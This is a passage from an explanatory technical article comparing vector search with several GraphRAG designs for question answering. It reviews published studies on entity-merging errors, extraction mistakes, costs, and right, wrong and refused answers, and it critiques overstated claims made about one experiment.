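The most direct way to fix Passage B is to add context before embedding it. The software can prefix each chunk with its article's title or with a short summary that a language model writes. Suppose the title is "Harbor Bank names Ana Ruiz finance director, 2019". Adding it might move the chunk's vector from (0, 1) to (0.5, 0.8), which would raise its similarity to the question from 0.71 to 0.97. The chunk would then rank second, ahead of Passage A, and contain everything the model needs to answer "Northway".

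Taghavi and colleagues tested a related fix. Their program found the entities in a document that searches were likely to miss, added background on them from Wikipedia, and stored the expanded version alongside the original. This raised nDCG@10 by an average of 4.5 points across eight encoders and three benchmarks. nDCG@10 is a score out of 100 for the first ten results, with more credit for relevant documents near the top. The gain for the first five results was 3.4 points.

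Adding a title takes almost no work. A written summary requires a model call for every chunk, and any mistake in it enters the index, where later answers can repeat it. Adding background from an outside source can confuse people who share a name. A private person like the banker probably has no Wikipedia article, so a program that looked up "Ana Ruiz" might attach the chemist's history to her chunk.

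The chemist's passage still ranks first, with a score of 0.99, when Passage B has the right title. Unless the software can exclude the chemist's passage by an identifier, the model has to detect that it describes a different woman.

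## How graph retrieval works, and the errors it adds

Unlike an embedding, a knowledge graph keeps a separate record of whom each fact is about. It stores each fact as a triple, such as (Ana Ruiz, worked at, Northway), in which a labelled edge ("worked at") joins two nodes (a person and a company). A program can start from the right person and look up her employers. But in many systems a language model puts the facts into the graph, and it makes errors of its own.

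### Designs that share the name GraphRAG

People use "GraphRAG" for at least four designs, which differ most in what the model finally reads.

| Design | What the operator builds | What a query does | What the model reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarised communities | A graph that a language model extracts from text, with a summary of each group of entities | Drafts partial answers from the summaries and combines them | Model-written summaries |
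| Curated graph | Facts from human editors or structured files | Looks up an entity and fetches its relations | Triples, sometimes with source text |
| Document graph | Links between articles, sections and paragraphs | Finds a passage and follows its links | Original passages |
| Spreading | Extracted triples, joined to their passages | Spreads a score outward from matching nodes | The highest-scoring passages |

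*From Local to Global* (Edge, Trinh and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known design, which was designed at Microsoft to answer questions about a whole collection, such as what its main themes are. A language model reads each chunk and lists the entities in it, the relationships between them and a short description of each. Software merges entities whose names match exactly. A clustering algorithm divides the graph into communities of closely connected entities, and the model writes a report on each community. To answer a question, the model drafts a partial answer from each batch of reports and rates its helpfulness from 0 to 100. The software discards answers rated 0, and the model combines the highest-rated of the others without going back to the original text. For a question about one person, a narrower search of the same graph can fetch only the edges around the entities in the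 question.

Curated graphs don't need a model to extract facts. Wikidata, a public database that volunteers edit, gives every entity a code. *Reducing Hallucinations in Multi-Hop Question Answering Using Wikidata-Based Retrieval-Augmented Generation* connects Wikidata to a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters. The model searches for a name, uses the candidates' descriptions to pick one, and lists the properties it needs, and a fixed query fetches them. If that isn't enough, the model can write its own query or read the start of the entity's Wikipedia article.

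In *Beyond Similarity Search*, Amin (2026) built a graph of 430,257 nodes from the filings that US companies and their directors submit to the financial regulator. The model's query only identifies the relevant companies. A fixed query then fetches each company's subsidiaries, directors and filings, and software extracts the text around keywords in those filings. Every edge is labelled with the number of the filing it came from.

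In a document graph, vector search could find Passage A, and a link could lead from there to Passage B in the same article. The graph contains no extracted relations that could be false, but it also doesn't record who "she" is, so the answering model still has to work that out. *LinearRAG* (2025) describes a related design that connects entities to the sentences and passages that mention them, without labelling how the entities relate.

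HippoRAG and its successor, HippoRAG 2, use spreading. *From RAG to Memory* (Jiménez Gutiérrez, Shu and colleagues, 2025) describes HippoRAG 2. A language model extracts triples from every passage. Software joins phrases with similar embeddings and links each passage to the phrases in it. For each question, vector search finds the five closest triples, and a language model discards the irrelevant ones. An algorithm called Personalized PageRank then spreads a score through the graph, starting from the entities in the remaining triples.

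The first HippoRAG started its search from only the names in the question. Matching the whole question to triples instead raised the average share of needed passages in the top five results from 74.6% to 86.4% on three sets of multi-hop questions. The filter added less than one percentage point.

### Ana Ruiz in a small graph

Suppose the graph holds three triples:

- (Ana Ruiz the banker, finance director of, Harbor Bank), from Passage A
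- (Ana Ruiz the banker, worked at, Northway), from Passage B
- (Ana Ruiz the chemist, worked at, Corvin Laboratories), from Passage C

A search for the name finds two person nodes. Only one has an edge to Harbor Bank, so the program chooses that one, follows "worked at", and returns Northway with Passage B as the source.

This depends on the extraction model having matched "she" in Passage B to the right person. If it received that sentence without the name, it may have skipped it or created a node called "She". Either way, no path leads from Ruiz to Northway, so a careful system will refuse to answer.

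The program may also have merged the two women into one node, as exact name matching would. That node then has "worked at" edges to both Northway and Corvin Laboratories. Each edge has a genuine source, but the triples don't show that the two edges describe different people.

Spreading suffers from the same two errors. Imagine a walker who moves along random edges and, at each step, has a chance α of jumping back to a starting point. A node's score is the share of time the walker spends there:

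$$p(v)=\alpha\,s(v)+(1-\alpha)\sum_{u\sim v}\frac{p(u)}{\deg(u)}$$

Here s(v) is the chance that a jump lands on node v, the sum covers v's neighbours, and deg(u) is the number of edges at u. With α = 1/2, jumps split equally between Ruiz and Harbor Bank, and each passage linked to the entities in its triple, the scores are:

| Graph | Passage A | Passage B | Passage C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0.133 | 0.067 | 0 |
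| "She" unresolved | 0.200 | 0 | 0 |
| Two women merged | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.044 |

In the merged graph, the chemist's passage gets the same score as the passage that contains the answer. HippoRAG 2 also gives each passage a small starting weight based on its similarity to the question, which would probably rank the chemist's passage higher.

### Facts lost or changed in extraction

*A Tale of Two Graphs* (2026) reports a check of 6,014 triples that a language model had extracted for research questions. In that check, 2.4% were classed as faulty: 1.48% were related to the evidence but not directly stated in it, 0.65% had no basis in it, and 0.27% distorted a relation's direction or meaning. At that rate, if errors were independent, a path of three triples would include a faulty one about 7% of the time. The check covered only extracted triples, so it couldn't count sentences the model had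 skipped.

Converting a sentence into a triple can reverse its meaning. *LinearRAG* gives the example of "Einstein did not win the Nobel Prize for his theory of relativity", which can become a triple stating that he won the prize for relativity. The same error could turn an acquittal into a conviction.

Even the example Edge and colleagues use to illustrate extraction includes a claim that its source text doesn't support. In the sample text, Quantum Systems acquired a chipmaker in 2016, and the chipmaker's shares have just begun trading. The extracted relationship adds that Quantum owned the chipmaker until it went public. That is plausible, but Quantum could have sold it earlier.

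Longer chunks would help a model match "she" to a name, and they need fewer model calls. But Edge and colleagues note that models miss more of what appears early in a longer chunk.

Different programs also build very different graphs from the same books. In *When to Use Graphs in RAG*, Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2025) found an average of 8.75 connections per node in HippoRAG 2's graphs of old novels and 1.48 in those from Microsoft's program. Part of the difference comes from links HippoRAG 2 adds between similar phrases and between phrases and passages, so its graphs don't necessarily contain six times as many facts.

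The lower figure is still a problem for multi-hop questions. Each edge has two ends, so an average of 1.48 connections per node means 74 edges per 100 nodes. Connecting 100 nodes into one network takes at least 99 edges, so the graph must have at least 26 separate pieces per 100 nodes, and a search that follows edges can't get from one piece to another.

### One person in two nodes, or two people in one

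Some of those breaks come from duplicates. If one chunk has "Ana Ruiz" and another "A. Ruiz", the program may create two nodes for the same woman. Lagnese and Gaur (2026) acknowledge in *SelfGraphRAG* that their system has no step for merging duplicates found in different chunks.

In *Less is More*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) argue that a graph with no merged entities is no better than ordinary retrieval, because nothing connects one chunk's facts to another's. Their program merges entities with similar embeddings and removes triples that a language model rates as unreliable. With 40% of the entities removed, a judging model usually preferred the resulting answers, with overall preference ranging from an even split to about 58% against 42%. On two of four document collections, they could remove 70% of the entities without the judging model rating the answers as worse.

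This is weak evidence that merging is safe for biographies. The judge compared how comprehensive, varied and useful the answers were, without an answer key to check them against. An answer that combined the careers of two women might even seem more comprehensive. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that at 70%, the program also merges entities that are only loosely similar. That may do little harm to a summary of farming methods, but when the entities are people, it combines different people into one.

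Rules can cause the same mistake. *Extracting ontology-compliant knowledge from scientific text describing irradiated materials* (2026) describes a pipeline that merges two nodes if their recorded properties are identical. If a graph of people recorded only a name and the type "person", this rule would merge the banker and the chemist.

Strict matching leaves more records of the same entity unlinked. Amin wanted to link subsidiaries to companies that file their own reports, but the lists of subsidiaries contain names without identifiers. Name matching produced 246 links for 200,869 subsidiary nodes, or 0.12%. Most subsidiaries probably don't file reports, so it is unclear how many links are missing. When a source supplies an identifier, the program can avoid both wrong links and missed ones.

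### Queries that miss part of the answer

Even with a correct graph, the answer can be wrong if the model writes the wrong query. Amin asked which jurisdiction was the most common place of incorporation for subsidiaries. The model's query counted subsidiaries by company instead of by place, and the model answered "Delaware, with 2,415". Delaware was right, but 2,415 was the figure for one company, and the true count was 62,504. The answer also cited 190 filings. The graph system passed six of 15 attempts at counting questions of this kind.

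A query can also retrieve only part of the answer. When Amin asked Claude Haiku 4.5 about someone with roles at three companies, its query found only one of the companies. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite produced no usable query and refused to answer. Amin tried each model once on the same question, so the results show only that the outcome depends on the model.

Amin's software lets a model rewrite a query once if the query fails, finds nothing or returns no company codes. The paper reports 19 rewrites in 60 attempts in one place and 34 in another. The total of 139 model calls fits 19, since 60 attempts at two calls each make 120, and each rewrite adds one more.

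Alsayyed and colleagues had similar trouble with Wikidata, where some facts were missing and complex queries sometimes failed. On 80 multi-hop questions, they could check 79 answers against the retrieved material, which supported 54 of them. Five of the 25 unsupported answers may still have been true, because they passed three other automated checks that compared answers with the known facts. Errors most often occurred when one fact was missing from a long chain.

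Row limits cause a less obvious error. A model often adds a limit to its query, such as 50 rows, to keep the result short. If the query covers several companies and all their subsidiaries, the first company can fill every row. The model then receives no rows for the other companies and reports that they have no subsidiaries. In Amin's data, 62 companies listed more than 500 subsidiaries, and one listed 2,780.

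Amin's fixed query prevents this by giving the model each company's total number of subsidiaries and up to 12 of their names. If the total is higher than the number of names, the list is incomplete. Even a complete result wouldn't prove that a company had no other subsidiaries, because US rules let companies leave out insignificant ones.

### Lost sources and outdated facts

Community reports can lose the link between a fact and its source. A report on Harbor Bank might cover Ruiz's career in one sentence drawn from several articles, and the answering model would then condense it again. Lagnese and Gaur point out that this loses the detail of individual triples.

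Edge and colleagues found mixed results when a judging model compared how well the answers helped readers make informed judgments. The judge's reasoning suggested that quotes, examples and citations were important, and the researchers thought better extraction prompts might preserve more of them. They didn't compare how often the systems invented facts.

The reports at one level can also leave out whole parts of the graph because, as *ReTAG* (2025) explains, some communities have fewer levels of subdivision than others. Copying the smaller branches down to the lower levels fixes this, and Edge and colleagues did something similar in their experiments.

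Outdated facts are a problem in every design. If Ruiz leaves Harbor Bank, an undated "finance director of" edge will still show her in that job. The question about her work before 2019 also needs dates, since a "worked at" edge doesn't show when she worked there. *A Tale of Two Graphs* describes a system that corrects or deletes an edge when new evidence contradicts it. For careers, that could erase true history, because a person's past job is still part of their record after they take a new one.

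Measurements of this error are scarce. Xiang and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which graph retrieval was 16.6% less accurate than ordinary retrieval on time-sensitive questions, but the comparison doesn't show how much of the loss came from outdated edges.

### When the model misreads a correct graph

A model can get the answer wrong even when its prompt contains the right triples. Li, Han and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Detecting Hallucinations in Graph Retrieval-Augmented Generation via Attention Patterns and Semantic Alignment*. They tested two small models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen2.5-7B, on single-step questions about films from the MetaQA dataset. Each prompt contained about 20 triples, including those that led to the answer.

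They measured two internal signals, much as Sun and colleagues had done for ordinary passages. Path Reliance Degree (PRD) is based on the triples along the shortest path from the entity in the question to the correct answer. While the model writes each word of its answer, its attention heads divide their attention among the earlier words. PRD is the share that goes to the path minus the share that goes to everything else, averaged over all layers, heads and answer words:

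$$\text{PRD}=\text{average}\,(a_{\text{path}}-a_{\text{other}})$$

The shares add up to 1, so the median PRD of 0.727 means that about 86% of attention went to the path.

Semantic Alignment Score (SAS) measures how closely the model's internal state matches the triples. For each of the T words or word pieces in the answer, the researchers took the vector h from a layer near the model's output. They compared it with a vector g for each triple on or near the path, and kept the highest cosine similarity:

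$$\text{SAS}=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\max_i \cos(h_t,g_i)$$

Li and colleagues split 5,000 answers at the median of each signal. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it overlapped too little with the answer key.

| | Low SAS | High SAS |
|---|---|---|
| Low PRD | 22.2% hallucinated | 5.0% |
| High PRD | 10.9% | 9.5% |

They conclude that models hallucinate when they rely too heavily on the shortest path or fail to absorb the retrieved facts. The second explanation has more support, because hallucinated answers had clearly lower SAS but only slightly higher PRD. Among answers with low SAS, those with more attention to the path had half as many hallucinations. This makes sense for single-step questions, where the path is the evidence the model needs, so it is odd to describe attending to it as a shortcut.

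Li and colleagues then trained a detector on these signals and some surface features of the answer, such as its length and number of commas. The scores below measure how well the detector ranked hallucinated answers as riskier than truthful ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Features | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| PRD | 0.550 | 0.507 |
| SAS | 0.632 | 0.633 |
| PRD and SAS | 0.657 | 0.673 |
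| PRD, SAS and surface features | 0.833 | 0.851 |

Most of the improvement over guessing came from the surface features, which reveal little about how a model uses a graph. In the main test, the full detector caught 52% of Llama's hallucinations and 55% of Qwen's. Only 56% of the Llama answers it flagged and 40% of the Qwen answers it flagged were hallucinated.

Both signals are also hard to use in practice because they depend on the path to the correct answer, which isn't available in a live system. An operator would have to substitute the path to the model's own answer, and an invented answer may have no path.

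### What a graph costs

Building a graph is slow mainly because a language model has to read every chunk. Edge and colleagues needed 281 minutes to process 1,669 chunks, about a million tokens, with GPT-4 Turbo. Amin embedded 508,714 shorter chunks for vector search in 87 minutes. That is roughly a thousand times as many chunks per minute, although the hardware differed, the encoder was very small, and GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model. Amin's graph was quick to build because the facts came from structured filings. Downloading the filings and embedding the text took 82% of the project's 252 minutes.

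Graph designs can also cost more per question. Xiang and colleagues report these averages for questions about novels:

| System | Tokens per question |
|---|---|
| Vector search | 879 |
| HippoRAG 2 | 1,008 |
| HippoRAG | 7,208 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, search around entities | 38,707 |
| LightRAG, a simpler relative of Microsoft's design | 100,832 |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, search across all communities | 331,375 |

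The paper's text gives much lower figures for two of these, up to 40,000 tokens for the search across communities and about 10,000 for LightRAG, so the exact token counts are uncertain. HippoRAG 2 uses few tokens at this stage because it sends the model a few original passages, much as vector search does.

To add a new article to a vector index, the operator only has to embed its chunks. For an extracted graph, a model must also find the article's facts, and software must match its people to existing nodes. But updating a graph can take less work when a fact changes. If Ruiz moves to another bank, the operator of a curated graph can edit a couple of edges without re-embedding any text. If the graph has community reports, a model would also have to rewrite every report that mentions her job.

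## Vector search against graph retrieval on complex questions

Building a graph takes more time and money than embedding the same text, so an operator needs to know whether it produces better answers. The most useful test comes from the National Innovation Centre for Data at Newcastle University, because it counted right answers, wrong answers and refusals separately. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Complex Question Answering using Simple Graph-based Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Wedge, Stutter and colleagues (2026) tested one model on 510 hard questions with three sets of tools. Adding graph tools to vector search more than doubled both the number of right answers and the number of wrong ones.

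### The Newcastle experiment

The questions come from MoNaCo, a set of 1,315 questions that crowdworkers wrote about Wikipedia. Answering many of them takes facts from dozens of articles. The correct answer to one lists every battle between the English and the Dutch in three wars, with the winner of each. Because Wikipedia changes constantly, Wedge and colleagues used a saved copy from August 2025, which had the sources for 1,207 questions. They drew 512 of these at random and dropped two that the model's content filter kept blocking.

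They turned the saved copy into a document graph. Software read the page markup and recorded each article's sections, each section's paragraphs, and the articles each paragraph links to, without using a language model to extract facts. The graph had about 5.8 million nodes, nearly half of them 500-character chunks with embeddings.

OpenAI's GPT-5.4, a leading model at the time, worked as an agent. It chose a search, read the results, and could search again for up to about ten rounds. There were three set-ups:

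- Vector only: a search that finds paragraphs by the embeddings of their chunks, plus a calculator.
- Vector plus graph: the same two tools and nine more, which could search article titles, list an article's section headings and infobox (the summary table at the top of many articles), read chosen sections, or follow links.
- No retrieval: no tools at all, so the model relied on parametric memory.

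All three prompts told the agent to answer "unknown" if it couldn't answer the question. The two retrieval prompts also told it to use only what it had retrieved. Llama 4 Maverick, a model from a different company, graded the answers against MoNaCo's answer key. Wedge and colleagues ran each set-up three times.

Neo4j, which makes the graph database used in the experiment, funded the work. Wedge and colleagues state in a longer version of the paper that the funding didn't influence the design, analysis or interpretation.

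### Right, wrong and refused

The counts below are medians of the three runs, so a column may not add up to 510. The last row is calculated from the others.

| | Vector only | Vector plus graph | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 58 | 142 | 174 |
| Wrong | 84 | 191 | 301 |
| Refused | 363 | 177 | 35 |
| Wrong ÷ questions attempted | 59% | 57% | 63% |

With the graph tools, the system refused half as often, giving 84 more right answers and 107 more wrong ones. The share of its answers that were wrong differed by only two percentage points, which is well within the margin of error for samples this small.

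This is still an achievement, because the system with graph tools attempted more than twice as many questions, and evidence for the extra ones was presumably harder to find. Telling the vector-only agent to guess more often would probably have raised its error rate. But with graph tools, someone who asks a question and believes the answer ends up with a false one 37% of the time, up from 16%.

These counts use a strict standard. An answer is right only if it contains every item in the answer key and nothing else, so a list with nine of ten battles counts as wrong, just like a list of ten invented ones. Wedge and colleagues therefore graded the answers a second time on a finer scale:

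| | Points | Vector only | Vector plus graph | No retrieval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete and correct | +1 | 59 | 145 | 174 |
| Incomplete, nothing false | +0.5 | 32 | 59 | 86 |
| Refused | 0 | 362 | 175 | 34 |
| Some items right, some false | −0.5 | 15 | 48 | 80 |
| Nothing right | −1 | 34 | 83 | 136 |
| Median net score | | 35 | 63 | 40.5 |

The graph system wins clearly on this scale. The strict scale subtracts wrong answers from right ones, and there the graph system scores −49, vector-only search −31, and the system without retrieval −127. The treatment of incomplete lists explains much of the difference. In one run, strict grading marked 189 graph answers and 84 vector-only answers wrong. Of these, 48 graph answers and 30 vector-only answers were incomplete lists that contained nothing false.

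The finer scale is fairer for measuring invented content, but it doesn't show that the graph tools led to fewer answers with false items than vector-only search. When the systems attempted a question, their answers contained at least one false item 35% of the time with vector-only search, 39% with the graph tools and 45% without retrieval.

The two gradings also disagreed about some answers. In one run, 14 of the graph system's answers were fully correct on the finer scale but wrong on the strict one. The strict grader's prompt contained the answer and the key but not the question, which may have caused some of these disagreements. They matter because changing one answer from wrong to right moves the strict net score by 2 points, and the two retrieval systems are only 18 points apart.

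Neither scale counts fabrications. When asked how many novels Ernest Hemingway wrote while living abroad, the vector-only agent found the right years but failed to retrieve some of the novels. Its total was too low, but it made nothing up. Wedge and colleagues call answers that differ from the answer key "hallucinated". They didn't measure faithfulness, because MoNaCo doesn't identify the passages that support each answer.

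### How much a wrong answer has to cost

The choice between these systems depends on λ, the cost of a wrong answer measured in right answers. On the strict counts, right − λ × wrong gives the two retrieval systems the same score when

$$58-84\lambda=142-191\lambda,\qquad\text{so}\qquad \lambda=\frac{142-58}{191-84}=\frac{84}{107}\approx 0.79.$$

Vector-only search scores higher if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than 0.79 times the credit for a right one. That threshold is the number of extra right answers the other system gives divided by the number of extra wrong ones. At that penalty, both systems score about −8, which is worse than the 0 a program would get by refusing every question.

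For the finer scale, λ can multiply the negative points. Vector-only search earns 59 + 16 = 75 points and loses 34 + 7.5 = 41.5. The graph system earns 174.5 and loses 107. The two scores are equal when λ = 99.5/65.5, or about 1.5, and both are still positive there. The same arithmetic shows which option scores highest at each cost:

| Highest score | Strict counts | Finer counts |
|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | λ below 0.29 | λ below 0.62 |
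| Vector plus graph | 0.29 to 0.74 | 0.62 to 1.52 |
| Vector only | Never | 1.52 to 1.81 |
| Refusing every question | Above 0.74 | Above 1.81 |

These values are approximate because they come from medians, and they depend on counting a partly false answer as half an error. If it counts as a full error, vector-only search overtakes the graph system at about 1.2 instead of 1.5.

The graph system is a sensible choice for a trivia game. When the question is whether a real person has a criminal record, λ is surely far above 2, and none of these systems should answer questions this hard without a further check.

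### Claims that go beyond the counts

With graph tools, wrong answers rose from 84 to 191 compared with vector-only search, and answers with at least one false item rose from 49 to 131. Compared with no retrieval, the same two counts fell substantially, by 37% and 39%. The counts don't support the claim in the paper's abstract that graph tools "can halve the number of hallucinated answers". Refusals did halve, as the paper's introduction reports.

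The graph system attempted 333 of the 510 questions (65.3%). It got 28% fully right, or 40% if incomplete lists with no false items count as successes. In *Independent study*, Neo4j's chief scientist, Webber, describes all the attempted questions as successes, writing that the system "successfully answered over 65.3% of the questions".

The article's headline figure, "80% more truthful", compares net scores on the finer scale, 63 for the graph system and 35 for vector-only search. It is a ratio of two differences, so small changes in either score move it a lot. Across the three runs, the graph system scored between 56 and 73 and vector-only search between 25 and 43. On the strict scale, vector-only search's worst run had a higher net score than the graph system's best.

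Webber also reports precision (the share of an answer's claims that match the key) from the best of three runs without saying so. These figures are 0.38 for the graph system and 0.18 for vector-only search, while the medians are 0.36 and 0.15. Using the best runs makes the graph system's relative advantage look smaller.

The National Innovation Centre for Data's *Graph-Powered AI Reduces Hallucinations and Boosts Answer Accuracy* describes the 29% and nearly 66% more carefully, as the shares of questions answered, and notes that the study used one model and one benchmark. But it also quotes Webber calling the graph system "both better and cheaper". The graph system used a median of 45,695 tokens, about 10% more than vector-only search, and was cheaper only per correct answer.

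### What the graph tools contributed

The agents hardly ever followed links. They never used the tool for finding the shortest path between two articles, and rarely used the ones for finding an article's neighbours or the paragraphs that link to it. They mostly searched for paragraphs and titles, looked at headings and infoboxes, and read the sections they wanted.

The title search is itself a vector search over the embeddings of article titles. A plain document store with titles and section headings could provide the same tools, and Wedge and colleagues don't claim that a graph database is the only way to provide them. The experiment therefore gives little evidence about whether relations between people, companies and places help a model answer questions.

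Reading whole sections could still help a lot with biographies. An agent that found the article on Ana Ruiz's appointment and read the whole section would get Passages A and B together.

The vector-only agent had no way to do this. Its vector search also seems to have been unusually bare. The query that Wedge and colleagues publish in the longer version returns each paragraph's text, some code numbers and a similarity score, but no article title. A paragraph that begins with "She" could therefore have reached the agent with no name attached. Adding titles might have narrowed the gap.

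The instructions differed too. Wedge and colleagues began with nearly identical prompts, but the agent with graph tools read too many whole articles, so they gave it a worked example of efficient searching. They also told it to always try a paragraph search before saying it didn't know, and reminded it that it could make several searches at once. Both retrieval agents had a general instruction to search again if they lacked information, but the extra reminders could have reduced refusals even without new tools.

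Wedge and colleagues treat the instructions as part of their method. That is reasonable for judging the method as a whole, but it leaves unclear how much of the gain came from the tools. The usual way to find out is an ablation, which removes parts of a system one at a time and repeats the test. They didn't run one because each combination of tools would need another three runs of 510 questions. One extra set-up with title search, section reading and the longer instructions, but no links, would have helped.

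Parametric memory also complicates the comparison. Wikipedia is a standard part of training data, and GPT-5.4 got three times as many questions right with no documents as it did with vector search. The instruction to use only retrieved text must have held back many answers that the model could have given from memory. Some of the graph system's right answers could still have come from memory once the agent had found a relevant article. The model would remember little about a company's private files, so the system without retrieval would do much worse on them.

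The document store was also easier to search than most. It contained the full text only of articles that MoNaCo lists as sources, about 28,000 documents, so there was less irrelevant material to confuse the agent.

### Answers found in one passage

Other comparisons help show which results depend on question type. Xiang and colleagues built GraphRAG-Bench, which has questions about old novels and medical guidelines at several levels of difficulty. (Another team's benchmark has the same name.) *RAG vs. GraphRAG* (Han, Shomer and colleagues, 2025) compared vector search with several graph designs on established question sets, using the same chunk size, embedding model and answering model wherever possible.

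The table gives accuracy for GraphRAG-Bench and F1 for the other two sets. F1 measures how well the words of an answer match the reference answer. The Microsoft figures for those two sets come from its search around entities.

| Questions | Vector search | HippoRAG 2 | Microsoft's GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novels, simple facts | 60.9 | 60.1 | 49.3 |
| Medical, simple facts | 64.7 | 66.3 | 38.6 |
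| Natural Questions (mostly one passage) | 64.8 | 61.0 | 63.0 |
| Novels, complex reasoning | 42.9 | 53.4 | 50.9 |
| Medical, complex reasoning | 58.6 | 62.0 | 47.0 |
| HotpotQA (multi-hop) | 60.0 | 63.0 | 61.7 |

For simple facts, vector search does about as well as the best graph design and much better than the worst. If the answer is in one passage and the search finds it, following connections from that passage mainly adds text the model doesn't need.

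A graph can also omit the answer. Han and colleagues tested a design that gives the model extracted triples without the source text. Its F1 on Natural Questions was 34.3, about half that of vector search. Only 65.5% of the answer entities for those questions were in the graph, so the extraction step had missed about a third of them.

Vector search beat graph retrieval by the widest margin in a test on small-business documents. In *Enhancing LLMs with Context-Specific Knowledge for Mitigating Misinformation in SMEs*, Islam, Sarker and colleagues (2026) tested three small models on 31 PDFs, mainly about cybersecurity for Australian small businesses. A typical question was which three security measures a guide recommends. Answers covered about 46% of the key points with vector search and 20–31% with graph retrieval.

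The documents suited vector search because they were mostly advice and policy, with few named entities in common, and the graph had only 2,135 edges for 1,896 nodes. The answer limits also favored vector search. Islam and colleagues limited graph answers to 128 tokens and four sentences but allowed vector answers up to 512 tokens, and shorter answers usually cover fewer points.

The study's hallucination figures are unusable. The study reports a "hallucination risk" of 0.3–0.7% for vector search and 8.8–10.5% for graph retrieval. For all six combinations of model and search, these figures match the ROUGE-L recall scores, which measure word overlap with the correct answer, to four decimal places. At least one set of figures must be a mistake, because a high score is good for overlap but bad for hallucination.

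The faithfulness scores are also inconsistent with the hallucination risk scores. Islam and colleagues define hallucination risk as the share of an answer that can't be verified against the retrieved documents, so an answer with almost no risk should be almost entirely faithful. But vector search scored only 0.20–0.28 for faithfulness, and graph retrieval scored higher with two of the three models. The study gives some evidence that vector search found more relevant text in these documents, but no evidence about which design leads to fewer invented facts.

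### Answers that join facts

Graph retrieval does better when an answer requires facts from several places, though the size of the advantage varies. On GraphRAG-Bench's complex questions, HippoRAG 2 beat vector search by 10 points for novels but only 3 for medical guidelines. Xiang and colleagues chose the guidelines because their concepts are tightly connected, which should have favoured a graph. Han and colleagues found almost no difference on the multi-hop part of NovelQA, another set of questions about novels, where HippoRAG 2 scored 47.8% and vector search 47.3%.

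The difference was larger in a smaller test. Dukuray, Pina and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Multimodal AI System for Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning, Object Sensing, and Damage Analysis*, showed answers from both designs side by side and recorded a vote for the better one. On 18 multi-hop questions, the graph answer won 15 times and the vector answer twice. On 22 questions with the answer in one passage, the vector answer won 9 times and the graph answer 4 times, with 9 ties.

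The pattern agrees with the larger studies, but these votes measure preference rather than accuracy. An answer that mixes up two people's careers could win a vote if it sounds confident. Dukuray and colleagues also sorted the questions into the two types only after the test.

Preferences are even less reliable when a language model is the judge. Han and colleagues had GPT-4o compare pairs of summaries, and its choice often changed when they reversed the order. GPT-5.4 had the same bias to a lesser degree. Microsoft's original evaluation of GraphRAG also used a language model as the judge, so its results need similar caution.

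Retrieving more evidence doesn't guarantee a better answer. On complex questions about novels, the first version of HippoRAG retrieved 88% of the evidence needed, compared with 64% for vector search, but its answers were less accurate (38.5% against 42.9%). HippoRAG 2 retrieved less of the evidence than the first version (70%) but also much less irrelevant text, and its accuracy was 53.4%. If a graph returns everything connected to a person, the model may answer less accurately even when the right passage is included.

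Xiang and colleagues cite a 16.6% loss of accuracy for graph retrieval on questions about time. The figure comes from Han's study, but that study's published results now show most graph designs doing better than vector search on such questions. On the temporal questions in MultiHop-RAG, a set of questions that mostly draw on several documents, vector search got 30.7% right and HippoRAG 2 got 49.9%. Only the designs built around extracted triples did worse than vector search.

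For long lists, like the battles in MoNaCo, the relevant facts are often together in one section or table, so the most useful tool may be one that finds the right article and reads that part in full. When the facts are in structured records, as with the company filings that Amin used, a program can look them up by identifier.

### Questions the documents can't answer

All 510 questions in the Newcastle test had answers somewhere in the saved copy of Wikipedia. The test therefore can't show what happens when someone asks about a fact missing from that copy, which is when a model has the most opportunity to invent one.

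MultiHop-RAG does include such questions, and the right response to them is that there isn't enough information. Han and colleagues report these results with Llama 3.1 8B as the answering model:

| Design | Comparison questions right | Temporal questions right | Unanswerable questions refused | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vector search | 57.6% | 30.7% | 96.0% | 67.0% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 58.4% | 49.9% | 85.7% | 70.3% |
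| Microsoft's GraphRAG, around entities | 60.6% | 50.6% | 80.1% | 69.0% |
| Microsoft's GraphRAG, across communities | 64.0% | 53.3% | 19.3% | 64.4% |
| Extracted triples only | 22.6% | 18.7% | 98.7% | 41.2% |

HippoRAG 2 has the best overall score, but it answered 14% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 4% for vector search and 81% for Microsoft's search across communities. The summaries Microsoft's method searches cover so much of the collection that they nearly always contain something related to the question, even when they don't contain the answer.

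Extracted triples led to the fewest unsupported answers because the design found so little information, but for the same reason it failed on most of the comparison and temporal questions.

A better graph made this problem worse. Han and colleagues built Microsoft's type of graph twice, once with GPT-4o-mini and once with the stronger GPT-4o, and used Llama 3.1 70B to answer:

| Graph built by | Overall accuracy | Unanswerable questions answered |
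|---|---|---|
| No graph (vector search) | 65.8% | 8.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.2% | 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 75.1% | 18.9% |

A stronger construction model consistently improved the overall score, but the rate of unsupported answers more than doubled. The paper's conclusion that a stronger model consistently improves performance holds for the overall score but not for this rate. The most accurate system also made up answers most often, so an operator who chose by accuracy alone would pick it.

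Han and colleagues didn't test why this happens. One plausible reason is that a richer graph returns more material about the people and companies in a question, and models seem to answer more readily when they have any text, as Joren and colleagues suspected. The test used models from 2024, and current ones may refuse more reliably.

Some evidence suggests that answers stay more faithful to the retrieved text with graph retrieval than with vector search. GraphRAG-Bench includes creative tasks, such as retelling a scene from a novel as a newspaper article, and measures how much of the result the retrieved text supports. For novels, the first HippoRAG scored 71.5% and vector search 49.2%. For medical guidelines, LightRAG scored 78.8% and vector search 36.7%. Not every graph design did well, though. The model also always had something to write about in these tasks, and GraphRAG-Bench doesn't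 report refusals separately, so its results don't show how these systems behave when the answer is missing.

### Using both designs

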